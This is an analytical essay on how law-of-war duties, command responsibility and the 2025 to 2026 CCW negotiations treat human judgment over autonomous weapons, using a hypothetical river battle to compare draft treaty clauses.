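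| NATO force | Whoever the contributing nation's rules name | Depends on the nation |

A state could truthfully say it had kept its commitment to human judgment over AI weapons whether a theatre commander made the decision the previous week or a platoon commander made it two seconds before a drone lost contact. Brookings (2024) and Tsinghua University also found that American and Chinese experts needed parallel glossaries to discuss military AI precisely. The American glossary defines the chain of command as a succession of commanding officers, which leaves no obvious place for command by committee.

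Centralised forces may in some ways find it easier to keep promises about human judgment over AI weapons. A government that issues one order to a handful of headquarters has fewer people to train and watch than one that relies on hundreds of captains. If China promised that no autonomous weapon would be released without a theatre commander's approval, it could probably enforce the rule for planned attacks. The strictest American rule similarly reserves certain approvals for three senior officials.

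Central approval differs from judgment about a particular target. Suppose, with invented figures, that a front sees 600 drone attacks a day and each needs five minutes' thought. One theatre commander would need 50 hours a day to consider them all, while 60 battalion commanders sharing the work would need 50 minutes each. The theatre commander would have to approve categories and areas instead, leaving other people or software to pick the targets. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the China specialist Larry Wortzel's view that shared command between commissars and commanders may hinder rapid decision-making with AI. A delay could give people time to object, but it could also lead a hurried leadership to take the committee's decision in advance and leave the rest to software.

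Centralised forces are also less centralised in practice than on paper. Russian crews improvised, and Chinese commanders have their emergency exception. Officers in either army who break a rule may find it safer to report that they followed it. Forces that delegate are more likely to apply rules inconsistently. In Ukraine, a person who can see the target usually decides, but hundreds of crews may apply the same rule in different ways.

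The claim is therefore right about issuing an order, but doubtful about the judgment that the order is supposed to secure. A centralised force could more easily keep a promise that assigns decisions to a high rank and covers planned attacks, while a force that delegates could more easily keep one that requires somebody to look at the target shortly before the attack. The hardest case is a leadership that distrusts its own officers, because it may prefer a munition that follows the plan exactly over a captain who might see a reason to depart from it.

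## What the law of war requires at each level of command

A general who plans an attack and a pilot who carries it out both have legal duties, whatever their army's doctrine about who decides. Most of these duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Britain, Australia, China, Russia and Ukraine belong to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never joined. Lawyers generally regard its core rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state, whether or not it has ratified the treaty.

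The Protocol mostly assigns duties by what people do, not by rank. In the river battle, where a brigade commander lets a captain use forty munitions to close a crossing, they would fall like this:

| Duty | Who carries it | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances (Article 36) | The state | Lawyers and testers, years earlier |
| Take constant care to spare civilians (Article 57, paragraph 1) | Anyone conducting military operations | The whole brigade, during its retreat as well as the attack |
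| Verify targets, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, refrain from disproportionate attacks (Article 57, paragraph 2a) | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | The brigade commander, her staff and the captain |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful (Article 57, paragraph 2b) | Nobody named | Whoever learns of the refugees and can still stop the munitions |
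| Prevent, report and punish breaches (Articles 86 and 87) | Commanders at every level | The brigade commander, the captain and their superiors |

When the brigade commander leaves the settings to the captain, she gives him a legal duty and keeps her own. She decided to close the crossing with these weapons, and he decided where and for how long they would search for targets. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Red Cross legal adviser Quéguiner (2006) argues that each link in a chain of decisions carries its own level of liability. Intelligence staff are responsible for unreliable information. Commanders can't be expected to inspect a distant target themselves, but they are responsible if they have good information and still make a wrong decision through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

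By this reasoning, whoever sets the cut-off in a targeting program may share responsibility for the strikes that follow, even if they chose none of the houses hit. A person who only supplies a list may object that he neither planned nor decided on an attack. That objection is more convincing from an analyst whose leads someone else checks than from one whose list goes almost straight to the air force.

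### Doubt and old information

An attacker must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, which is less than certainty. Quéguiner writes that an attacker in doubt must look for more information, and that bombing on mere suspicion is unlawful. He criticises American attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003 that relied on intercepted satellite telephones, because a telephone may have passed to someone else. Officers in Gaza described the same weakness twenty years later.

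The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Britain declared that this applies only to "substantial doubt" remaining after an assessment of the available information. Neither the Protocol nor the declaration gives a percentage. A captain who chooses between a 70% and a 95% confidence threshold, probably with no lawyer present, is therefore partly deciding how much doubt the law allows.

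Information also goes out of date, and Quéguiner notes that the attacker has to update it if time passes between the plan and the attack. This counts against treating a thorough plan made at dawn as sufficient judgment for the river munitions' attack at 11:30.

### Stopping an attack

Two incidents from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, both described by Quéguiner, show that the duty to stop an attack can fall at either end of the chain of command. On April 14, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and the planners called off the attack. In the other incident, a pilot who had already released a weapon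 at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods.

Some lawyers doubt that soldiers low in the chain of command can judge proportionality, which means weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. A tank driver ordered to destroy one bridge may not know that the plan is to destroy every bridge on the river. Quéguiner accepts the difficulty but replies that a driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least pause and ask for confirmation. This is reasonable, because the driver doesn't need to understand the whole campaign to suspect that its planners didn't know the civilians were there.

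Autonomous munitions complicate the duty to cancel an attack. Britain declared that this duty binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel (Gaudreau, 2003, *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*). Once the radio link fails, there may be nobody who can. The earlier duty to choose suitable weapons and methods then matters more. If the captain expected refugees and still set the munitions to continue without contact, he failed in that duty before launch.

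### The Swiss reservation

Switzerland once tried to apply the precautions in Article 57 only to commanders of a certain rank or higher. When it signed the Protocol on December 12, 1977, it declared that paragraph 2 imposed obligations "only upon commanders at battalion or group levels and those of higher rank". It kept the limit when it ratified. *Ratification of the Protocols by Switzerland* (1982), a notice in the Red Cross's journal, dates the ratification documents to February 11 of that year. The reservation added that the information available to those commanders when they decided would be decisive.

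The Swiss worried that the phrase "those who plan or decide" in Article 57 would burden junior officers with responsibilities that normally belonged to their seniors. A lieutenant in close combat may have two minutes to decide, with a poor view and no legal adviser. Some violations of the article can amount to war crimes, so several delegations at the treaty conference wanted more precise wording.

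The Red Cross's commentary says that a very large majority of delegations wanted one rule for all situations, including close combat, and that armies should train junior soldiers to apply it. No state formally objected to the reservation, but Gaudreau feared it would considerably narrow the group of people the article binds.

Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand dealt with the same concern differently. Their declarations, collected by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, exempt no rank but limit the information by which a court may judge commanders "and others responsible for planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks". A lieutenant who shells a farmhouse would have to take precautions, but a court could not blame him for missing something he could not reasonably have known.

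Mission command encourages armies to move decisions down the chain of command, and under the Swiss version, doing so could also have reduced their legal duties. A battalion commander who planned to shell the farmhouse would have had to check for a family inside. If she had let a captain plan it, he would have had no such duty under Article 57, although other rules would still have forbidden him to attack civilians deliberately.

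Switzerland withdrew its reservations on June 17, 2005, according to a note later added to Gaudreau's article. WIPO now lists only an unrelated Swiss declaration. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the rank limit failed, because Switzerland never fought a war under it and dropped its reservation to another article at the same time.

Still, the episode is useful to anyone who wants to require human judgment at a particular rank. A rule that only a colonel may release a weapon adds a safeguard, but it sounds similar to a rule that only colonels have to take precautions, which removes one. A new treaty meant to adopt the first rule could be worded so that it mistakenly adopts the second as well.

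Swiss legal support remains concentrated at higher levels of command, which is probably unavoidable. *Targeting in the Swiss Army* (Articles of War, 2026), by Robert Kolb, a law professor in the Swiss high command's legal section, describes a chart that a commander's legal adviser must complete for every planned target. It covers identification, expected damage and possible precautions, such as a different fuse or time of attack. The adviser recommends whether to attack but is not supposed to act as a "watchdog" or "decision-maker". In one exercise for senior officers, a division commander wants to delay an enemy for an hour by shelling a narrow passage near Basel, where 20 to 30 wounded enemy soldiers are lying. A captain making the same choice in a hurry would have much the same duties but might not have the chart or a legal adviser.

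### Responsibility for subordinates

Articles 86 and 87 are the basis of command responsibility, under which a superior can be criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Besides the crime itself, a prosecutor generally has to establish three things:

- Effective control: the superior had the real power to prevent or punish the crime, whatever the organisation chart said.
- Knowledge: the superior knew about the crime or, in the case of a military commander, should have known.
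- Failure to act: the superior did not take the necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power.

The knowledge required to hold a superior responsible varies. The test in Article 86 is whether superiors "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies a "should have known" test to military commanders. Its test for civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, is more lenient and requires that they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

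Suppose one of the river munitions mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the farmer. The likely legal position depends on what people knew:

| Before the attack | The captain | The brigade commander |
|---|---|---|
| Tests had shown that the munitions often attack tractors, and the captain knowingly sent them over a harvest | Possibly guilty of a war crime | Liable if she knew or should have known and failed to act |
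| The same test report lay unread in his files | Probably failed to take feasible precautions; a war crime is harder to prove | Perhaps open to discipline for poor training |
| Tests had found no such error, and nobody had reason to expect one | Probably broke no rule | Probably broke no rule |
| The munitions had hit two tractors that week, and he changed nothing | Much closer to the first case | In serious difficulty if she had the reports or failed to ask for them |

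The second case seems to be the sort of carelessness that "should have known" covers, but that standard applies to a superior's knowledge of a subordinate's crime. A munition has no guilty mind, so it cannot commit a crime, and Articles 86 and 87 refer to subordinates and other "persons". If the captain was careless without committing a crime himself, the brigade commander may have nothing to be criminally responsible for.

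National law can be stricter about negligent superiors and still require an act by a subordinate. Switzerland's criminal code, quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, provides for up to three years in prison if a superior negligently fails to prevent a subordinate's war crime.

### Miller's definition of control

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses these duties to define meaningful human control. Miller, a US Army lawyer, starts from the fact that commanders have never controlled every pull of a trigger. The law holds them responsible because they control the operation as a whole. Meaningful human control should therefore be the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly, and a weapon's design should let commanders do three things:

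1. understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
2. limit at least the time and area in which it operates;
3. investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Miller tests the definition on an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and is slightly worse than a person at telling them from civilian vehicles. On a road far from any town, the commander could use it within limits of time and place, at hours with little traffic, and with roadblocks to keep civilians out. That would free her helicopters, whose pilots are better at telling soldiers from civilians, to fight in the towns. Closer to a town, she might also need to program it not to attack hospitals, religious buildings or crowded districts. If it still could not tell tanks from cars reliably enough, a person would have to supervise or approve its attacks.

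Similarly, a commander may instruct a weapon in advance to continue an attack if jamming cuts off contact, but only if the attack would be lawful without supervision. Otherwise, the weapon must stop. A weapon that cannot take such an instruction and has no protection against jamming should be used only where its use would be lawful without supervision.

This proposal's main strength is that a weapon can fail it. The river munitions meet the second requirement because they accept a box and a time window. They may not meet the first if nobody can tell the captain how many tractors they will hit at a threshold of 70%. They could also fail the third, because a munition that dives into its target destroys much of the evidence unless it has already transmitted its data. Miller thinks that if investigators cannot find out why a system made an unforeseen decision, commanders will have to restrict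 it heavily or stop using it.

The definition is somewhat circular because command responsibility presupposes effective control, so it cannot by itself establish how much control is enough. The three requirements mostly determine that, but the second requires only that a commander be able to set limits. How narrow those limits must be depends on the ordinary rules about civilians, which each commander applies to the facts. This approach is legally sound, but two states could accept Miller's definition and still disagree about whether the river box is too large.

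### Corn's tested machine

Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, argues that soldiers are themselves autonomous because they use their own judgment in situations that no training can fully reproduce. Commanders cannot be certain that soldiers will obey the law, but may lawfully send them into battle because training and responsible command justify a presumption that they will. Corn argues that a state should field an autonomous weapon only once it can show that the weapon deserves at least similar "compliance confidence".

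In this argument, a weapon's context matters as much as its intelligence. Neither an anti-personnel landmine nor the Phalanx gun on a warship can judge whether its target is lawful. Many states have banned the mine, because anyone may step on it, but few people object to Phalanx, because hardly anything except an attacking missile flies low and very fast towards a warship. Confidence in a weapon in one place and role therefore does not automatically extend to its use in another.

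A commander who relies on an AI weapon depends on evidence about its past behaviour, as with a soldier. Getting enough of that evidence is difficult. To be 95% confident that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, testers need about 3,000 independent trials with no wrongful attacks. They may have to start again if the software changes or the weapon is used in a country where civilian vehicles, such as tractors, are different. Armies do not test soldiers this way, so nobody has a precise human error rate for the weapon to match.

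Weapons running the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. If one soldier in forty fails to recognise a white flag, the other thirty-nine may still hold their fire, but forty munitions with the same software will probably all miss it if one does. The munitions can therefore pose a much greater risk of disaster than a platoon, even if their average error rate is no worse.

### The accountability gap

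A soldier who murders a prisoner can go to prison, but if a machine attacks someone who is surrendering, there may be nobody to convict. The machine has no intent, the operator did not intend that attack, and the commander may have had no reason to expect it. Critics call this an accountability gap. Miller discusses the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's version of the argument, in which commanders use a weapon as designed and tested and apply every reasonable control, but it still does something unforeseeable.

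Delegation can widen the accountability gap even when the error was foreseeable. Suppose an engineer knows that the latest software confuses harvesters with armoured carriers, while the captain knows that farmers near the river are harvesting. Anyone who knew both facts would see the danger, but neither of them does. Criminal liability usually depends on what a particular person knew or should have known, and dividing decisions among many people also divides the relevant knowledge.

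Miller replies that such an error is truly unforeseeable only the first time, and that any military technology can fail this way. A satellite-guided bomb, for example, may go astray through no fault of the pilot. Miller adds that even an innocent error obliges commanders to investigate and prevent it from happening again, so a commander who ignores it and keeps using the weapon may face prosecution. Michael Meier, a US Army law-of-war adviser whom Miller interviewed, says the test is whether the commander had good grounds for trusting the weapon.

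An error that is new to one unit may be familiar to another, which weakens the first reply. The test warnings about Patriot, for example, never reached its operators. Shooting down friendly aircraft by mistake is not a war crime, but a warning about civilian vehicles could also fail to reach operators. Each software update can also introduce a mistake nobody has seen before. Miller's argument works best if armies share incident reports quickly and record which software version each unit was using.

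The comparison with the guided bomb overlooks where the error occurs. The bomb missed a target that a person had identified, while an autonomous weapon may hit exactly what it aimed at after selecting the wrong target. If nobody looked at that particular tractor, it is fair to ask whether anyone did everything feasible to verify it. Miller could answer that the commander verified the situation by choosing a road with no civilian traffic and closing it. That answer would be persuasive for an empty desert road, but much less so for a road beside a village at harvest time.

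Investigation is the best of the three replies because commanders can investigate even when nobody deserves punishment. Miller expects complex cases to need a high headquarters with technical experts. Such an inquiry could combine what the engineer and the captain each knew, and the next captain who received its findings could no longer claim ignorance.

Honest mistakes by people often go unpunished too, so part of the accountability gap predates AI. Autonomous weapons widen it because an act that would be a crime if a soldier did it deliberately can count as an accident when a machine does it. Military discipline covers some of these cases, since an army can dismiss an officer for carelessness without proving a war crime.

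The state's responsibility is broader because it does not depend on any individual's guilt. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable, where the case demands, to pay compensation for violations. But if the engineers, the captain and the brigade commander all took every feasible precaution, there may have been no violation, and the farmer's family would then have no claim under that article. Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof of a commander's guilt. This would give governments a reason to test their weapons carefully, though a captain at the river would feel that pressure only if his superiors passed it on.

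## How commitments on human judgment are worded

The law of war binds everyone who plans or decides on an attack, but it does not specify which of them must examine an autonomous weapon's target, or how recently. Diplomats in Geneva have been trying since 2014 to agree on something more specific under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

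### Where the negotiations stand

The treaty's expert group adopted a report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning provisions that could go into either a treaty or a voluntary code. These provisions describe autonomous weapons, prohibit some uses, require "control and human judgment", and list measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

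The Review Conference ended on November 21 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news service JURIST, the conference told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

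The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law is enough. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a treaty, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. China's position was less clear. At the September preparatory meeting, it welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which would let it back or resist a treaty later.

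A state can oppose a treaty without opposing the idea of human control. Russia told the same meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. A government can promise human control on those terms without changing anything its army does. The drafters will therefore spend two years arguing over the forms and methods without knowing whether their wording will bind anyone.

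### From December to September

The expert group worked from a "rolling text" that the chair kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the group's usual abbreviation, dates from December 18, 2025. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists further versions from June, July and September. The table compares the December draft with the text as it stood in the group's final week. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war.)

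| December 2025 | Final week, September 2026 | What the change conceded |
|---|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", with context in a separate paragraph | Less suggestion that a person must control the weapon continuously |
| Compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" | Compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict | Less room to bring in other law, such as human rights law |
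| States "should ensure" human judgement through listed measures | An introduction that makes the measures neither mandatory nor optional | Each side can keep its own reading |
| Limits on the "number of engagements" | Missing from the chair's proposal, which kept "scale of operation" | The most countable limit |
| The weapon cannot "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention | No material change unless a person makes or authorises it | A person may be able to authorise changes in advance |
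| Use only against "military objects", within a defined perimeter | The target restriction had gone by July | Targets that are military only because of how someone is using them |
| States "shall refrain" from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Deleted on September 3 | Any commitment at the factory gate |

In the United Nations transcript for September 3, the chair explained the last deletion by saying that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

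Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria complained more bluntly at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

### Control and human judgment

Delegates spent much of the final week on the order of the words "human", "judgment" and "control". In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel argued that "human judgment and control", presented as a single concept, encourages people to expect ongoing human control of the system. Israel wanted the wording to allow for judgment exercised through design, settings and planning. Britain also preferred the new order, arguing that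 human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon within the law. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest a machine controlling itself.

The new word order changes less for an army that delegates than this argument implies. Under either wording, a box that a person drew on a map controls the forty river munitions. Neither version settles whether that person must be the brigade commander, the captain or an engineer at the factory.

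In the next sentence, which mattered more, the chair proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Israel feared that this would require a person to make a determination for each use. Norway and Pakistan feared that a single determination before activation would be enough. Pakistan warned that a state could fulfil its duty by making that determination in good faith, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the weapon afterwards.

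Building on an Irish text, Norway therefore proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments", including when circumstances change. Singapore had already called a similar Irish phrase impossible to apply to air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that its proposal would not require constant control, but that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, somebody must be able to act on it then.

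This answers Singapore's example fairly well, because the lawfulness of shooting down a missile is unlikely to change in eight seconds. It does not resolve the case of a munition that circles above a public road for six hours without a radio link. Under Norway's wording, the captain at the river would have to either do without such munitions or close the road so that nobody needed to reassess anything. A rule that forced this choice would change what armies do, which probably explains much of the resistance to such a rule.

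### "Responsible chain of command"

Under the December draft, states would ensure that autonomous weapons operate "under a responsible chain of command and control". According to the next sentence, this includes having a human assess legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's September 1 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), described a similar link in paragraph 36 of the July draft, in which a "responsible chain of command" would oversee the weapon so that a human could assess its compliance with the law and ethics.

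Israel found this combination confusing and wanted to keep only the first sentence. Two days later the chair split one of the listed measures into two items, the first containing only its opening. He did not name the measure in his explanation, but his description best fits the chain of command. Armenia welcomed the revised text's continued reference to a "responsible human chain of command and control".

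Separating the two ideas makes the requirement for a responsible chain of command very easy to satisfy. Additional Protocol I already requires armed forces to be under a command that is responsible to the state for its subordinates' conduct, so a regular army has such a chain from the start. The expert group's 2019 guiding principles already used the phrase "a responsible chain of human command and control".

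The wording does prevent a company from running a weapon from outside the chain of command, and software from launching one on its own authority. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that chains of command "will and must always be human", and on that view a machine could not be a link in one. Hepworth and colleagues' proposal, in which a machine splits up its mission and delegates parts to other machines, would be hard to reconcile with that view.

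But any human link satisfies the phrase. A Chinese theatre headquarters, a Ukrainian crew leader and an Israeli officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a name are each part of a responsible chain. The phrase guarantees that an investigator can find somebody who was in charge, but it does not require that person to have known anything about the target.

### What delegates put on the record

Governments also tried to shape the text by stating how they understood it. Hours before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding of paragraph 25, which describes autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that what matters is what a system "is capable of" doing, and that its purpose or primary function is irrelevant. Anduril's Altius drone would therefore probably count as autonomous under the Geneva group's reading, although the American approach can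 class it as semi-autonomous because of how a force uses it.

The chair also explained "specific group of targets" much as the Pentagon defines its "specific target group", and specified that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves. This helps with the brigade's scattered tanks because the staff did determine the formation, but the chair did not explain how far the tanks can scatter before they stop being a formation.

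Türkiye then made a long statement limiting its acceptance of the text. Its main points were that:

- "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law;
- the phrase does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use;
- paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier;
- "must" reflects only the obligations that each state already has.

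The second point gave up nothing that others were still demanding, since Norway and Pakistan both supported text ruling out constant direct control. The third matters more for delegation. If a colonel authorises a munition in the morning to widen its search area by up to 50% "as needed", it can later do so without asking anyone and still stay within parameters that a human authorised. On Türkiye's reading, that could satisfy a rule meant to stop weapons from changing their own missions.

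A statement by one government does not bind the others, but Türkiye and any other state that favors the statement's interpretation can cite it in 2027. The measures are just as open to interpretation. The Red Cross told the group that all of them are required, even if the details vary. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for use in specific circumstances.

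### What a commitment can fix

An army that delegates can move whatever a commitment leaves loose. It is therefore worth asking of each text what exactly it fixes.

The loosest commitments place only a general duty on the state. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it accept that military AI needs to be accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control", and that relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care".

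The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have produced similar texts. The blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for "appropriate human involvement". About 60 states endorsed it, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, signed the final document, and that the United States and China did not sign.

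These general duties have two advantages. They cover all military AI, including software like Lavender that recommends targets to a person, whereas the Geneva text covers only weapons that can act without human involvement. And a state cannot escape its duty by delegating a decision to a lower rank. But almost any way of dividing up decisions would satisfy a duty of "appropriate" involvement. A different adjective would not help. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group that promoted the phrase "meaningful human control", conceded that "meaningful" was a placeholder and said that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open.

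A design requirement specifies what a weapon must allow people to do. The December draft called for autonomous weapons that "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a way of destroying or neutralising themselves. The Red Cross explained that measures worded with "can" require users to be able to do these things, but not necessarily to do them. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A careful captain without a working abort signal lacks the capacity to do anything about the refugees.

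A requirement for the capacity to abort suits delegation well because the abort button stays with the weapon, whether a general or a lieutenant controls it. Its weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to be watching when the button should be pressed. The "and/or" in the December wording also lets a state replace the button with a timer that destroys the munition at a set time.

A commitment can also name a role or a rank, though diplomats have mostly avoided doing so for decisions close to the use of force. The Political Declaration calls for "senior officials" to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, rather than individual decisions to fire. The December draft referred to "those responsible for their use", which describes whoever the army has put in charge.

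Naming a rank would be the most direct way to specify which human decides, but also the easiest to get around, because staff officers routinely sign on behalf of their commanders. If a treaty required a colonel's approval, a busy colonel would end up approving categories, as a theatre commander would. Requiring only a lieutenant's approval would add nothing in most armies. Careless wording could also excuse junior officers from some of their own duties, as the Swiss reservation did.

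A required procedure specifies a step that somebody must complete, such as a legal review, a training course or a determination before launch. Norway suggested a practical one when it defended limits on the number of engagements. After a certain number, a person would have to authorise the weapon again. Procedures can be applied at any rank, and they leave records. But an army can comply by doing only the minimum they require, and officers' accounts from Gaza suggest that a hurried unit may do even less.

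### Limits and bans

Limits on targets, area and duration apply to the weapon's behaviour, so they are the same whether a general or a captain launches it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued for such limits for years, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a clause restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The clause would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which is a military objective only through its use and may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

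The river munitions would already comply, because their settings allow attacks only on military vehicles. The brigade would lose the option of attacking infantry in civilian lorries. The clause would not protect a farmer whose tractor the software mistook for a tank.

Limits on area and duration would be more effective, but only if they contain numbers. The ICRC told the group that the draft measures set no maximum area or time. If users can choose their own limits, they could allow a weapon to operate across a province for a month. Yet no single number would suit every situation, because an area of two square kilometres is large near a village but too small for a submarine drone.

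Drafters would also have to decide whether limits apply to each weapon or to the whole attack. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so a cap of one engagement per weapon would let the captain's forty munitions make forty attacks. An area limit per weapon has the same flaw, because forty munitions with adjoining boxes of two square kilometres could cover 80 square kilometres. The limits need to apply to the whole attack, but commanders can disagree about where one attack ends and the next begins.

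A ban on a class of weapon leaves the least to delegate, because nobody in the chain of command can permit the weapon's use. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "designed or used" so that a person's presence triggers them, or whose target profile represents people. The words "or used" matter in an army that delegates, because they extend the ban to commanders' decisions. A drone that can recognise both vehicles and people might be lawful when it leaves the factory, but a captain who switched on the setting for people would break the rule.

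The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk violating the law, for instance by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Armies that fight mostly against infantry would lose a great deal by giving up these weapons, and they could reply that a weapon limited to a trench line with no civilians nearby poses much less risk. This reply is reasonable about the risk to civilians but weaker about the risk to surrendering soldiers, since surrender is at least as likely in a trench as anywhere else.

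The ban would not cover the strikes on homes in Gaza, because an officer approved each one. It also would not cover the Ukrainian drones that lock onto a soldier the pilot has marked on the screen, provided the drones cannot choose targets on their own.

The definition of the weapons a ban covers can matter more than how strict the ban sounds. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five basic characteristics: they are lethal, nobody can intervene at any point in the mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be prohibited, any weapon with an off switch would be allowed, and China could sign the ban without giving up any weapon a sensible commander would want.

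### One clause in three versions

Suppose the expert group wanted a single clause on human judgment in 2027. It might consider these invented versions:

- **Judgment clause:** States shall ensure appropriate human judgment over every use of an autonomous weapon system, within a responsible chain of command.
- **Sign-off clause:** No one may activate an autonomous weapon system unless a commander with authority to approve the attack has examined the target area within the previous hour and recorded the reasons for attacking.
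- **Clock clause:** An autonomous weapon system may attack only objects that are military by nature, in an area of at most two square kilometres that a person has observed within the previous 30 minutes. It must then stop unless a person has looked again and renewed the attack.

At the river, the munitions start at 06:00 and have orders to continue until noon. Refugees reach the road at 09:10.

| | Judgment clause | Sign-off clause | Clock clause |
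|---|---|---|---|
| Who can satisfy it | Anyone in the chain | The brigade commander, or the captain if she has delegated approval | Anyone who can see the road and renew the attack |
| Looks at the road required | None | One | Twelve |
| Latest time the attack can continue without another look | 12:00 | 12:00 | 09:30 |
| Least effort that complies | Pointing to the plan and the captain's training | Signing a form before launch | Glancing at a screen every half hour |

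The judgment clause changes nothing for the brigade, because its commander thought about the crossing, the captain thought about the settings, and both belong to a responsible chain of command. Armies of any quality would comply equally well.

The sign-off clause requires an identifiable person to look at the place before the attack, which would have been a real improvement on some of the practices described in Gaza. But the brigade commander can delegate approval to the captain, who may be able to pass it to a lieutenant, and the lieutenant may write "as ordered" under reasons. The clause also requires the look to fall within the hour before activation, not the hour before the strike. If the captain examined the road at 05:00, a munition could strike at 11:55, almost seven hours later.

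The clock clause correctly measures the time from the last look to the attack. Under it, the munitions could keep attacking for at most 20 minutes after the refugees arrived, instead of almost three hours. An army that delegates can comply without moving any authority up the chain of command. The captain can give the job of looking to a corporal with a small drone, as long as the corporal is allowed to stop the attack.

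This version has serious drawbacks. An enemy who jams the radio link only has to wait half an hour for the munitions to stop attacking. The captain could send fresh ones every 30 minutes, but forty munitions divided among twelve launches is about three at a time, which may not stop an armoured column. The clause also requires only that the corporal look, which falls short of judgment. A corporal who has renewed the attack ten times may renew it an eleventh time without really taking in what is on the road.

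Adding an idea from the sign-off clause would help. The person who renews the attack should know what it is for and have the authority to call it off without asking anyone. This fits mission command quite well, and the person would not need to be a colonel.

Many governments would object to the numbers. Canada argued in September that measures should depend on context, and Russia wants to choose its own. The clause could instead require a maximum interval but let each state set it in advance for each type of weapon and setting. This would prevent a captain from changing the limit during a battle, though a state could still set a bad one.

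### Why the nuclear promise is short

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment, which the White House reported in one sentence, does not define "human", "control" or "decision". The two governments could not agree on much else about military AI.

The United States and China could do so because both hold nuclear authority at the top. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear attack. In China, the authority belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Neither government needs a rule to determine which officer counts as the human decision-maker. The decision to use nuclear weapons is also rare and easy to recognise, whereas there may be hundreds of drone attacks along a front line in a day, and somebody could describe each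 as a separate decision or as part of one made the day before.

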